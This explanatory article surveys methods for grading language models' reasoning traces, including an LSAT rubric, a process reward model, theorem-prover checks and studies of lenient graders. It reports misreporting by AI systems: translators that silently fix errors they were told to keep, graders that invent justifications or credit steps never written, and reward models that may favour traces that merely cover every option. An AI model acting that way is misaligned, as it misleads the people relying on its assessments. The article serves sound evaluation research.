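A rubric lets evaluators grade what a model wrote. Ku designed one for the LSAT, using LSAC's official explanations of 209 questions from two past tests. The explanations label each option right or wrong and give the reason. A person who had scored a perfect 180 on the LSAT reviewed them.

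Grading takes two passes. The grader first notes whether the trace treats each option as right or wrong or doesn't address it, and gives one point for each verdict that matches the official one. Only for options with matching verdicts, the grader then compares the trace's reason with the official reason and gives another point if the underlying logic is the same. Unaddressed options earn nothing. With five options the maximum is 10 points, and Ku divides the total by 10 to get a score from 0 to 1.

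The street-lamp item has four options, so its maximum is 8 points.

| Option | Trace 1 | Trace 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | **2.** It rejects A as irrelevant, which is correct, since running costs have no bearing on burglars. | **2.** It rejects A as a matter of cost, which is the same reason. |
| B | **1.** It is right to reject B, but a fall in other towns is relevant. B is wrong because the argument doesn't require it. | **0.** It doesn't address B. |
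| C | **1.** It is right to accept C, but its only reason is a shared word. | **0.** It doesn't address C. |
| D | **1.** It is right to reject D, but its reason contradicts the passage's conclusion. D claims more than the argument needs. | **0.** It accepts D. With the wrong verdict, no reason can earn a point. |
| Total | **5 of 8** | **2 of 8** |

Trace 1 got four of its five points for verdicts. Each trace got one point for reasons. Any trace with correct verdicts on every option gets half marks regardless of its reasons, so evaluators should report scores for verdicts and reasons separately.

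Borderline cases also need written rules. Trace 2's answer of D implies that B is wrong, so a grader who counted implied verdicts would give the trace 3 points. A lenient grader might accept "irrelevant" as a reason against B and give trace 1 a sixth point.

The same difficulty occurs in real traces. Option E of the playing-card question is that every government that issued paper currency in the 1600s left records of it. E is wrong because the conclusion would not follow from it. In its trace, Claude Opus 4 rejects E partly because it "isn't necessary", which is the test for a necessary assumption that DeepSeek-R1 also applied. A strict grader would accept the verdict but withhold the point for the reason.

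A summary such as GPT-5's can also score too low, because it may leave out reasons that the full trace contains.

### What the average scores mean

In Ku's study, traces that led to the right answer scored 0.89 on average, and those that led to a wrong answer scored 0.47. The rubric guarantees much of this difference. A trace that argues for a wrong option misjudges both that option and the correct one, so it loses four of the ten points and can score at most 0.6. An average of 0.47 is nearly four fifths of that maximum, so these traces may have reasoned fairly well about the other three options.

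A fairer comparison would count only the reasons against distractors that the trace correctly rejected, but Ku doesn't report those figures. The average of 0.89 would also be too high if graders were more lenient towards traces with the right answer, as they often are.

### A process reward model trained on the rubric

Grading every trace against an official explanation is slow, and most questions have no such explanation. Ku therefore used the rubric to train a process reward model, which scores the reasoning instead of only the final answer. Ku trained the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to predict rubric scores, using 209 examples that each had a question, a trace and its score. The trained model then graded traces from the original model. Training took 71 minutes on one graphics processor.

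Ku tested the result on the 77 questions of the April 2025 LSAT. The small model wrote five traces for each question, and the reward model chose the one it scored highest. Ku compared this with taking the first answer and with majority vote, which keeps the most frequent of the five answers.

| Method | Logical reasoning (50) | Reading comprehension (27) | All (77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 26 | 14 | 40 (51.9%) |
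| Majority vote | 25 | 18 | 43 (55.8%) |
| Reward model's choice | 31 | 18 | 49 (63.6%) |

The reward model beat majority vote by only six questions. It was right on nine that majority vote got wrong, and wrong on three that majority vote got right. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the reward model is better. The gain over a single answer is more convincing. In other runs on the same test, with different prompts or shuffled options, the small model got between 38 and 43 questions right, well short of 49. Ku calls the results preliminary, and a larger test could settle whether the reward model is better than majority vote.

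It is also unclear what the reward model learned. Ku read the nine questions on which it beat majority vote and found that it had chosen traces that dealt more carefully with each option. Those traces might have given better reasons, or the model might have learned to prefer traces that mention all five options, since the rubric gives no credit for omitted options. Some of the gain could also come from the reward model solving the question itself, because when scoring it is prompted to judge which option is best and how likely the reasoning is to produce the correct answer, as well as the quality of the reasoning.

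A model can discuss every option and still reason poorly. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examined reasoning models' failures on questions about what characters in a story believe. When the models could see the options, they often stopped working through the story and looked for superficial justifications for each option. Removing the options raised their scores substantially. A grader that rewards traces for covering every option would favour this weaker reasoning.

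A useful check would be to replace the good reasons in a trace that discusses every option with bad ones of the same length. If the reward model's score hardly changed, it would be measuring whether the trace discusses each option.

### When one good reason is enough

One objection to both methods is that a solver who has proved one option correct need not refute the rest. The clearest case is arithmetic, as in Balepur, Palta and Rudinger's example of 2 + 2 × 2, with 4 and 6 as the options. It is hard to say why 4 is wrong without first working out that the answer is 6, and then 4 needs no separate refutation.

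On logic questions, whether the objection holds depends on the question type.

| Question type | Is a complete case for one option enough? |
|---|---|
| Must be true | Yes, if the passage guarantees that the option is true. |
| Sufficient assumption | Yes, if the conclusion follows once the option is added. |
| Required assumption | Yes, if the argument fails when the option is false. |
| Flaw | Usually, if the argument clearly makes the error described. A vague description may need comparing with the others. |
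| Strengthen or weaken | No, if the question asks which option does so "most", since several may have some effect. |
| Best statement of the main point, or most strongly supported claim | No. The question asks for a comparison. |

Each "yes" depends on the item having exactly one correct option. The objection therefore applies to assumption questions such as the street-lamp item, but not to the many questions that ask for the best or strongest option.

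The rubric can also score a complete argument too low. Suppose a trace on the street-lamp item said only: "C, because if the whole fall came from under-reporting, there was no real fall for the lamps to explain." That is a complete case for C, yet it would earn 2 points out of 8, the same as trace 2 and fewer than trace 1. For question types where one proof is enough, evaluators should grade the case for the chosen option on its own and treat the reasons for rejecting the other options as extra evidence.

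That evidence is still useful because a solver's apparent proof can contain a mistake. A model that negates "always" as "never" may wrongly conclude that the argument requires D. If it also has to explain why C is wrong, it may find that the argument fails without C too, and go back to look for its mistake.

A solver can also work by elimination, soundly refuting A, B and D and choosing C because it is the only option left. This earns 7 of 8 points under the rubric and is a valid way to find the answer on an exam. It is riskier outside an exam, because all the options may be wrong.

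The simplest way to avoid penalising short but sound traces is to ask the model for a reason against every wrong option. Ku's study included such a prompt, which changed the accuracy of each of the six larger models on the 1,037 older questions by less than one percentage point. Penalising the model for a missing reason is then fairer, although reasons written on request may not be the ones that led it to the answer.

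## Checking each step with a theorem prover

When an answer follows strictly from the passage, evaluators can check the reasoning without an official explanation or a grader's opinion. They translate the passage and the reasoning trace into formal logic and run a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. Most errors in this method come from the translation, and the method doesn't suit the many exam questions whose answers don't follow strictly from the passage.

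### Translating a passage into logic

Take this short argument:

Every committee member who backed the plan lives in the old town. Rosa is a member and does not live there. So she did not back the plan.

First-order logic, the usual target language, has names for individuals (rosa), predicates for properties and relations (Backed), connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then") and quantifiers (∀ for "every", ∃ for "some"). The argument becomes:

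- Premise 1: ∀x ((Member(x) ∧ Backed(x)) → OldTown(x))
- Premise 2: Member(rosa) ∧ ¬OldTown(rosa)
- Conclusion: ¬Backed(rosa)

Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every possible situation where all the premises are true. To test this, a prover adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and looks for a contradiction. Here, the prover assumes that Rosa did back the plan. She is a member, so by premise 1 she lives in the old town, which contradicts premise 2. The premises therefore entail the conclusion.

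The same test works on any sentence in a trace. A sentence is provable if the premises entail it, refutable if they entail its negation, and undecided if they entail neither. "Every committee member lives in the old town" is refutable, because Rosa doesn't. "Every member who lives in the old town backed the plan" is undecided. It looks like premise 1 but reverses it, and the passage leaves open whether some members in the old town opposed the plan.

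A prover can search forever, so evaluators set a time limit. The limit seldom matters for short texts. In *Quizzing the Translation*, Suo and Emami (2026) ran Vampire, a widely used prover, 14,293 times on short formulas, and it never reached the five-second limit.

### How MATP classifies a trace

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a grading system called MATP (Multi-step Automatic Theorem Proving). Each of their items gives a model some premises and a candidate conclusion. The model writes out its reasoning and then answers "true" if the conclusion follows or "false" if it contradicts the premises. MATP grades the result in five steps:

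1. It splits the trace into sentences and discards those with wording that suggests doubt, such as "possible" or "not necessarily".
2. GPT-4o translates the premises, the remaining sentences and the candidate conclusion all at once, which helps it use the same predicate for the same idea throughout.
3. Vampire tests the candidate conclusion against the premises. If the result disagrees with the answer key, or the formulas don't run, GPT-4o translates everything again. After three failed attempts, MATP drops the trace.
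4. Vampire tests each sentence of the trace against the premises. Provable sentences count as correct, and refutable and undecided ones count as errors.
5. MATP builds a proof path. It goes through the correct sentences in order and keeps each one that doesn't already follow from those it has kept. The path is valid if the kept sentences entail the conclusion by themselves, without the passage. (If the key is "false", they must entail the conclusion's negation.)

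The results put each trace in one of six classes.

| Class | Answer | Errors in the steps | Valid proof path |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Right | No | Yes |
| T2 | Right | Yes | Yes |
| T3 | Right | No | No |
| T4 | Right | Yes | No |
| F1 | Wrong | No | Either |
| F2 | Wrong | Yes | Either |

Here is one invented trace about Rosa for each class of right answer. In all four, the model goes on to answer "true".

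- **T1:** "Every member who backed the plan lives in the old town. Rosa is a member and does not live there."
- **T2:** "Every member who backed the plan lives in the old town. Every member who lives in the old town backed the plan. Rosa is a member and does not live there."
- **T3:** "Rosa is a member. She does not live in the old town."
- **T4:** "Every member who lives in the old town backed the plan. Rosa is a member and does not live there."

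The T2 and T4 traces both reverse premise 1. The error doesn't affect T2's conclusion, because the other two sentences are enough to prove it. T4's conclusion is based only on the reversed rule, and it wouldn't follow even if that rule were true, because the rule doesn't cover members who live elsewhere.

F1 covers some odd failures. GPT-4o correctly derived that a character called Bob was white, then gave the wrong answer. A small LLaMA model repeated "Every lorpus is a numpus" until it had written 20 steps.

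### What the proof path misses

None of the four traces about Rosa states the conclusion, though most real traces do. Suppose the T3 trace ended with "So Rosa did not back the plan." That sentence follows from the passage, so MATP would count it as correct. MATP would also add it to the proof path, because the earlier steps don't entail it. The path would then contain the conclusion and so entail it trivially. This would move the trace from T3 to T1, and the same ending would move the T4 trace to T2. A trace consisting only of "Rosa did not back the plan" would also be rated T1.

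The published algorithm removes repeated steps but not steps that restate the conclusion. MATP still recognised all 50 of the T3 traces Zheng and colleagues built to test it. Either those traces left out the conclusion, or the code has a filter that the paper doesn't describe. Anyone who reuses the method should remove steps equivalent to the conclusion before testing the path. The prover can find these by checking whether the step and the conclusion entail each other.

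With those steps gone, the path test becomes too strict. The T3 trace about Rosa would satisfy most readers, who have premise 1 in front of them, but it fails the test because it doesn't repeat that premise. Zheng and colleagues list omitted premises as a common cause of T3. Adding the whole passage to the path wouldn't help, because the passage entails the conclusion by itself, so every trace with the right answer would pass.

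T3 therefore includes both brief but sound traces and traces that prove the wrong claim. For example, GPT-3.5 had to judge the claim "Fiona is not big" but instead proved that Anne was big. Its answer was right only because the two claims happened to have the same truth value.

MATP probably also marks steps in valid proofs by contradiction as errors. A trace might read, "Suppose Rosa backed the plan. Then she would live in the old town. That contradicts the passage." If the translator renders the supposition as a plain claim, Vampire will refute both it and the sentence after it. MATP's filter removes the last sentence because it treats "contradict" as a sign of doubt.

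### Results on 10,830 traces

Zheng and colleagues collected traces from ten models, five of them reasoning models, on 1,083 items from three datasets. ProntoQA-OOD uses invented words, as in "every gorpus is a zumpus". ProofWriter has simple rules about people and animals. FOLIO has human-written items about real-world topics, in language closer to everyday use.

To test how well MATP judges individual steps, three of the researchers labelled the steps in 600 of the traces by hand. The table compares MATP with two language models prompted to grade the same steps. It reports macro F1, the average of a grader's F1 scores for the three labels (true, false and unknown). The F1 score for a label combines the share of steps with that label that the grader finds and how often the grader is right when it assigns that label.

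| Dataset | MATP | GPT-4o as grader | DeepSeek-R1 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA-OOD | 94.3% | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| ProofWriter | 91.2% | 49.4% | 42.4% |
| FOLIO | 84.4% | 45.2% | 37.6% |

The prompted graders date from 2024 and early 2025, and macro F1 makes them look worse than they were. A grader that passed every correct step but mixed up "false" and "unknown" every time would score 33%, even though it flagged every error. The two models did often confuse these labels, but they also made the more serious mistake of rejecting correct steps that relied on several premises at once.

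The gap was much smaller on classifying whole traces. Zheng and colleagues made 50 traces of each class from T1 to T4, using standard proofs from ProntoQA-OOD. They damaged some of the proofs by adding a negated premise or replacing key steps with irrelevant ones. MATP classified 99% of the traces correctly, DeepSeek-R1 90% and GPT-4o 81%.

On the original traces, MATP found differences between models that accuracy did not show. On ProntoQA-OOD, more than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's traces were T1. General models such as LLaMA 3.1 8B answered about as accurately but often had no valid proof path. Even the reasoning models produced some T3 and T4 traces on ProofWriter. These comparisons may partly reflect style, since a model that repeats every premise will pass the path test more often than one that leaves them unstated.

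On FOLIO, the shares of T2 and T4 rose for every model, partly because of translation errors. In one DeepSeek-R1 trace, the step "A pet dog is a type of pet" is true by definition. GPT-4o translated it as "every dog is a pet", which can't be proved or disproved from the passage, so a trace that should have been T1 was classified as T2.

### Checking a step against its stated reasons

MATP tests whether each step follows from the passage as a whole, regardless of the reason given in the trace. For example, the step "Rosa did not back the plan, because she is a member" would pass if the translator kept only the claim about the plan.

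*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two stricter tests. Each step must follow from the premises the trace cites for it (local validity), and the conclusion must follow from the premises the trace used (global validity). The bad reason about Rosa's membership fails the local test. Repeating the conclusion doesn't help a trace pass, because the conclusion isn't one of the premises. The T3 trace about Rosa would pass if it added the conclusion and cited premise 1, even without writing the premise out.

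The drawback is that the trace must make clear what each step relies on. Wu and colleagues gave models a fixed template for their proofs. They used a language model to fill in references such as "from the previous step" and then to translate the steps for the theorem prover Prover9.

The best version of this checker agreed with human experts on 98.8% of steps and 95.2% of whole proofs. When language models judged the proofs directly, they agreed with the experts on 77% to 87% of steps and 71% to 84% of proofs, even with reference answers. However, the conditions favoured the prover, because a program had generated all 900 problems from logical formulas and the translator had examples that paired such formulas with their wording. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real reasoning is more ambiguous.

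Their problems give a model a true conclusion to prove in as many different ways as possible. The share of valid proofs therefore shows how often a model's reasons for a true conclusion are good. That share was 90% for Gemini 3 Pro, 51% for o3 and 10% for GPT-5.1. Asking for many proofs probably lowered these figures, because it encourages a model to include weak attempts. The most common errors were deductions that didn't follow and steps with too few premises, and models often made up an intermediate claim to reach the conclusion.

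Ordinary traces rarely cite their premises, so an evaluator has to reconstruct them. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a system that does this with a premise tree. A language model picks out sentences that make checkable claims and links each to the earlier sentences it depends on. The system looks up factual claims on the web and uses Z3, a solver that can also handle numbers and functions, to test whether each step follows from its premises.

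The tree also shows how errors spread. ReasonDiag's interface marks each error in red and outlines later steps that depend on it, even if those steps are otherwise sound. One user followed a wrong answer back through a 97-step calculation to the point where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it.

In a test on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors (recall), and 31% of its warnings were correct (precision). GPT-5 with a simple prompt had a recall of 66% and a precision of 43%. ReasonDiag raises so many false alarms partly because it is designed to flag every small leap or unstated assumption, as well as facts for which the web search found no clear evidence. It is useful for deciding which steps to read, but its warnings are not good evidence that a trace is bad.

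*VeriCoT* (2025) describes a more lenient way to handle unstated premises. When a step is undecided, a language model suggests missing premises from the passage or from common sense, and the system keeps those that are consistent with what it has already accepted. A trace about Rosa that left out premise 1 would then pass. But the T4 trace might also pass, because its reversed rule is consistent with the passage. Evaluators should therefore list the added premises and check that each is in the passage or is uncontroversial.

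### Errors in translation

On the two simpler datasets, MATP's translations nearly always gave the result in the answer key. On FOLIO, 96% of the translations ran, but only 71% of those matched the key, even after up to three attempts. MATP therefore dropped 32% of the FOLIO traces. The ones it kept probably had simpler wording, so its FOLIO classifications may not hold for the rest.

Using the key to choose a translation is also impossible outside an exam, where there is no key. Even when there is one, a wrong translation can agree with it. Suppose GPT-4o drops "member" from premise 1 and writes that everyone who backed the plan lives in the old town. The conclusion about Rosa is still provable, so MATP keeps the translation. It will then approve a step in which backers outside the committee live there too, although the passage contains no information about them.

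Errors in the dataset may explain some of the mismatches on FOLIO. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, audited 275 FOLIO items and found wrong formulas in 42.5% of them and wrong labels in about 8%. When they ran a solver on FOLIO's own formulas, the result differed from the label 18% of the time. Zheng and colleagues used a different part of the dataset, but errors may be just as common there.

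Small translation errors can change the result. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a translator that writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, which a solver treats as unrelated predicates. In FOLIO, GPT-4o often translated "either … or" so that both options could be true, despite a warning in the prompt. It also left out facts when a sentence contained several, such as that the group who recorded a song were a boy band.

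Measures of translation quality can miss such errors. Zheng and colleagues report that 88% of GPT-4o's translations of FOLIO premises were logically equivalent to the reference formulas, but the measure they used is largely insensitive to quantifiers. When Suo and Emami swapped "every" and "some", the measure detected the change no better than chance.

Newer models translate better. Suo and Emami cite an accuracy above 90% for frontier models that receive a fixed list of predicates. Brunello and colleagues also gave models the predicates, and Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter open model, matched 74% of their corrected FOLIO formulas and 51% of the originals. But even at 90% accuracy per sentence, a translator would get all of a six-sentence passage right only 53% of the time, assuming independent errors, and it would still have to translate the trace.

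#### Translators that repair mistakes

A theorem prover can catch a bad step only if the translator preserves the error, and some translators correct it instead. If the translator turns the reversed rule in the T4 trace into premise 1, the prover will accept it. The best evidence that translators make such corrections comes from mathematics, where they translate statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

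In *LeanSide* (2026), a study of a system that checks students' proofs, experts found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, that would have kept the statement from compiling. The system corrected the error, although it was instructed to keep the student's meaning.

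Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, call this silent correction. They altered 12,784 valid steps to make each one invalid, then checked whether a prover could still prove the translations. All four specially trained translators often corrected the errors, and those that translated valid steps best tended to do it most. General models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less. A strong general model is therefore probably the safer choice for checking traces, though nobody seems to have run this test on everyday language.

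#### Checking the translation

When a trusted formula exists, evaluators can use a prover to test the translation. Suo and Emami generate statements that a good translation must entail, which catch lost content, and statements that it must not entail, which catch added content. For premise 1, "every member who backed the plan lives in the old town" should follow, but "every member lives in the old town" should not. Their method scored the reference formula above a deliberately damaged version in over 99% of 1,865 test pairs.

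Evaluators who have no trusted formula to compare against can translate a text into logic, back into ordinary language, and then into logic again. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a system that does this and uses a solver to compare the two formulas. The formulas could match even if both are wrong. If the first formula reverses premise 1, an accurate translation back will state the reversed rule, and the second formula will match the first. Someone should therefore also compare the returned sentence with the original.

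When a step fails, the system in *SymDiag* (2026) can describe a counterexample, which is a situation where the premises hold and the step is false. It also looks for signs that the failure comes only from the translation. For the reversed rule about Rosa's committee, a counterexample would be a member who lives in the old town and opposed the plan. A reader can see that the passage allows this. If a counterexample is absurd, such as a pet dog that isn't a pet, the fault is in the translation.

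### Which questions a prover can settle

A prover works best on questions whose answers follow strictly from the stated rules, such as the ordering and grouping puzzles that used to have their own section on the LSAT. Suppose Kim, Lee and Mo each give a talk, Kim speaks before Lee, and Mo doesn't speak first. The possible orders are Kim-Lee-Mo and Kim-Mo-Lee. "Kim speaks first" must be true, because its negation contradicts the rules. "Lee speaks last" could be true, because it is consistent with them.

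In *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), a language model writes puzzles of this kind as programs for the theorem prover Z3. The paper counts programs that fail to run separately from programs that run but give the wrong answer. The second kind of failure is harder to notice because a program based on a misread rule can run without producing an error message.

Must-be-true questions also suit a prover, with one change to MATP's method. The method assumes that every candidate conclusion is provable or refutable, but distractors on these questions are often undecided. In the LSAT item about the Quebec Bridge, for example, the passage neither proves nor refutes that finished bridges were unsafe. An evaluator should therefore test each option separately and expect only the correct one to be provable. A counterexample is then the reason to eliminate a distractor. If a trace labels an undecided option false,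 that step is wrong, even though rejecting the option is right.

| Question type | What a prover can test | What remains for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering and grouping | Whether an option must or could be true under the rules | Checking the translation |
| Must be true | Whether the passage entails the option | Deciding which background knowledge to allow |
| Sufficient assumption | Whether the conclusion follows once the option is added | Checking the translation of loosely worded arguments |
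| Flaw | Whether the conclusion can be false when the premises are true | Deciding which option describes the error |
| Required assumption | Whether the conclusion would be false without the option | Judging whether the argument loses its support without it |
| Strengthen or weaken | Very little | Judging how much an option changes the support |

The types that suit a prover least (required-assumption, strengthen and weaken questions) make up about a third of ReClor's test set.

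A prover can't identify the correct answer to the street-lamp item by negating each option. The new lamps and the fall in reported burglaries don't entail that the lamps deterred burglars, so the prover returns "undecided" for that conclusion before any option is negated. If the correct answer, C, is negated, the fall came entirely from residents reporting fewer burglaries. The conclusion is still undecided, because the lamps could have deterred some burglars while something else attracted others. Negating A, B or D also leaves it undecided. Negating C removes the evidence for the conclusion without making it false, and a prover can't detect that because it tests only whether a statement follows from the premises or conflicts with them.

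An evaluator could add a rule to close the gap, such as "if the fall was not due entirely to under-reporting, the lamps deterred burglars". The prover would then find that the conclusion follows with C and not without it, but only because the evaluator wrote C into the rule. A different rule, "if burglars always avoid well-lit streets, the lamps deterred them", would make the conclusion follow with D instead. The first rule is also untrue in general, since extra police patrols could have caused a real fall.

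The same problem affects traces on this item. Trace 1's claim that burglars do not avoid light is undecided, because the premises don't mention burglars' habits. The sensible remark that a fall in other towns might point to a wider trend is also undecided. MATP would count both as errors. The option-by-option rubric is a better check for items like this, because it gives credit for good reasons that fall short of proof.

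## How graders miss bad reasoning behind a right answer, and how to correct for it

People and models grading reasoning against a rubric tend to be too lenient when the reasoning ends in the right answer. On an exam where models get nearly everything right, this leniency can affect almost every trace. Evaluators therefore need to measure how many bad traces their grader passes and correct their results for this.

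### Planted flaws behind right answers

The most direct evidence comes from mathematics. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took sound solutions to math problems and added flaws to the reasoning while keeping the right answers. Their dataset, VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning), has 1,001 items based on school word problems and harder competition problems, each with one of four types of flaw.

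| Flaw | Items | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 258 | They deleted a fact from the problem, so the solution uses information that the problem doesn't give. |
| Shuffled reasoning | 259 | They put the steps in random order. |
| Missing reasoning | 228 | They deleted an essential step. |
| Circular reasoning | 256 | They had a language model write a solution that asserts the answer in academic language without deriving it. |

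Nine reasoning models and 195 people marked solutions from 0 to 3, and any mark below 3 counted as catching the flaw. The instructions included six marked examples, including a shuffled solution and one with a missing premise, which both lost marks.

Two control sets of 861 items each showed how well the graders did when the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong. The models also solved the original problems. The people did all four tasks on a smaller set of 240 items, all from the easier word problems.

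| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Passing sound reasoning with a right answer | 90.5% to 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Catching bad reasoning with a wrong answer | 97.4% to 99.9% | 80.3% |
| Catching bad reasoning with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

The models almost never gave full marks to a solution with a wrong answer, but they often gave full marks to flawed solutions that reached the right answer. The oldest model, o1, caught 25.2% of the flaws in solutions with right answers. GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%.

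People graded better than most of the models, and they scored only 6.3 points lower at grading than at solving problems. But their items were easier, and they marked down 17% of the sound solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5%. So Claude Fable 5 was probably a better grader than the average participant.

A language model had written the wrong-answer solutions, so the graders might have caught them by recognising its style. To check this, Sun and colleagues made 240 new wrong-answer solutions in the style of the original solutions. Five of the grading models still caught between 89% and nearly 100% of them.

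### Which flaws get through

Most of the models recognised circular reasoning. Many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing. People were also close to chance on missing steps.

In one example, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The task is to find how far he rode between the stops. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives 25 as the answer without mentioning the 15 miles. DeepSeek-R1 identified the missing step but gave full marks, on the grounds that the student must have done the subtraction "internally".

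The four flaws are not equally serious. A shuffled solution still contains every step, and a reader can usually put them back in order. GPT-5.4 described the order of one such solution as not ideal but found no real logical flaw. Some teachers would agree, although the instructions required a deduction, so some of the low scores reflect a disagreement about standards. Missing steps are more worrying, because the omitted step may be one the model could not have justified.

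### Why graders pass them

Sun and colleagues attribute the failures largely to answer confirmation bias. The grader works out the right answer, finds it in the solution, and then judges the steps too generously.

The graders' traces fit this explanation. Sun and colleagues classified them with Claude Haiku 5.5 and found that graders often solved the problem first and compared answers. They then missed the flaw, or noted something odd and made up a justification for it. Such justifications largely disappeared when the final answer was wrong. One circular solution cited a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and stated that a collection contained 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation the student never wrote.

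These classifications are rough. Claude Haiku 5.5's labels matched human labels only about three quarters of the time, and for the closed models it had only summaries to work from. A trace also may not show what led the grader to its verdict.

An experiment on four open models gives stronger evidence. The researchers took flawed solutions that a model had passed and added 1 to the final answer, making it wrong. They recorded the model's activations (its internal signals) at the position of the wrong answer. Then they gave the model the original solution, with the right answer, but substituted the recorded activations. Depending on the model, this changed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts to "incorrect". Replacing the answer in the text had a similar effect. The reasoning steps were the same throughout, so the right answer was part of why the models had passed the bad reasoning.

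The models didn't necessarily find the flaw once the right answer was gone. In one published case, a model rejected a circular solution after the swap only because a number in the answer was wrong, and didn't mention the circular argument. A grader that can't see the answer might therefore still miss the flaw.

Strict grading instructions are not enough either. These open models were prompted to reject any solution with a logical gap, even if its answer was right. Sun and colleagues give a breakdown for three of them, and none of the three rejected more than half of the shuffled solutions or more than 41% of those with a missing step.

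Sun and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training that rewards right answers rather than good reasoning, but they didn't test this. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such training still improves reasoning. Their proof assumes that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, so rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning on average. Both views could be correct, because a model can learn to write good reasoning without learning to grade it. Wen and colleagues measured the improvement with a small model as grader. They checked its reliability by hand, but any bias towards right answers would still affect their figures.

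### Process reward models

Process reward models fail in a similar way. Sun and colleagues tested three of them on VAIR, along with Jev, a model that grades whole solutions. Each caught 42% to 68% of the flaws behind right answers. They flagged most circular solutions but only 18% to 49% of the missing steps.

One possible reason is that these models score each step too much in isolation. A step can be valid in itself even when the step that should come before it is missing. Another may be how developers label the training data. To score a step cheaply, they often have a language model continue the solution from that step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can fill in a missing step and still reach the right answer, so the bad step gets a good score. The LSAT reward model learned from rubric scores instead, so it may have avoided this problem.

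Specific criteria seem to help graders detect unsound reasoning behind right answers. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a grader to apply a separate rubric to each problem. It reached an F1 score (which reflects both misses and false alarms) of 0.69 on this task, compared with 0.38 for an existing process reward model. Part of the gain may come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the rubrics and supplied the training scores.

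### From mathematics to logic questions

VAIR contains only mathematics, so applying its results to logic questions is an inference. Wu and colleagues provide some direct evidence that model graders fill in missing steps in logic too. They describe a proof that drew a conclusion from two facts but left out the rule connecting them. The theorem prover rejected the step, while the model graders passed it. In another case, a model grader rejected a valid step that combined several premises. These single examples don't show how often either mistake happens.

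The bias could be stronger on exam questions like the street-lamp item. Informal arguments nearly always leave something unsaid, which gives a lenient grader more chances to fill in missing steps. Suppose a trace says only, "The whole fall might have come from under-reporting, so the argument requires C." A grader who knows that C is right may add that there would then be no real fall for the lamps to explain. But the bias could also be weaker, because traces on these questions are often short and a grader can compare each reason with a reference explanation. Only a test on logic traces can show which effect is larger.

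### How people read flawed explanations

Human graders also miss errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short text. The researchers left some explanations intact and introduced an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail into the others. Readers reported an error in 69% of the explanations with contradictions and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those with omissions. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the intact ones.

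Readers also reported errors more often when the wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps") than when it was confident ("definitely"), in 50.4% versus 40.5% of explanations. Their trust in the system hardly changed.

Readers who missed a planted error trusted the system about as much as readers of intact explanations did. People who agreed with the system's judgment tended to trust the system and were less likely to report an error, though Park and colleagues do not claim that agreement made them less attentive. The percentages may not apply to logic questions, because moral questions have no answer key and the pictures may have made the explanations more persuasive.

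Six models that looked for the same errors also missed omissions more often than contradictions, catching 30% to 68% of the omissions and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Asking again helped little. In a test with five attempts per explanation, the grader found only 42% of the omissions at least once.

Changing the prompt helped more, though at a price:

| Prompt | Omissions caught | Intact explanations wrongly flagged |
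|---|---|---|
| General question about errors | 31% | 20% |
| List of error types | 79% | 20% |
| Question aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% |

The list of error types was clearly better than the general question. The most pointed question caught more omissions but wrongly flagged half of the intact explanations, so the number of omissions caught doesn't by itself show which prompt is best.

### Measuring a grader

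Sensitivity is the share of flawed traces that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of good traces that it passes. An evaluator can measure both as follows:

1. Define a flaw before anyone starts grading. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, let their annotators ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer, whereas Sun and colleagues counted shuffled steps as a flaw. Different definitions will give different flaw rates for the same traces.
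2. Hide the answer key and the final letter. Remove sentences such as "so it must be C" and words such as "certainly" too.
3. Ask for a verdict on each step before an overall verdict. For each step, the grader should name what it relies on, check that this is in the passage or an earlier step, and say whether anything is missing.
4. Collect traces that end in the right answer and that at least two experts have judged sound. Plant one known flaw in some of them and keep the others sound.
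5. Run the grader on all these traces, without saying which are which, and calculate its sensitivity and specificity.

Hiding the answer letter from the grader is a sensible precaution, but Sun and colleagues didn't test it. A strong grader can solve the question anyway, and the reasoning often reveals which option it supports. Evaluators can check whether hiding the letter helps by showing the grader the same traces with the right letter, with a wrong one and with none. If the verdicts on individual steps change with the letter, the answer is influencing the grader.

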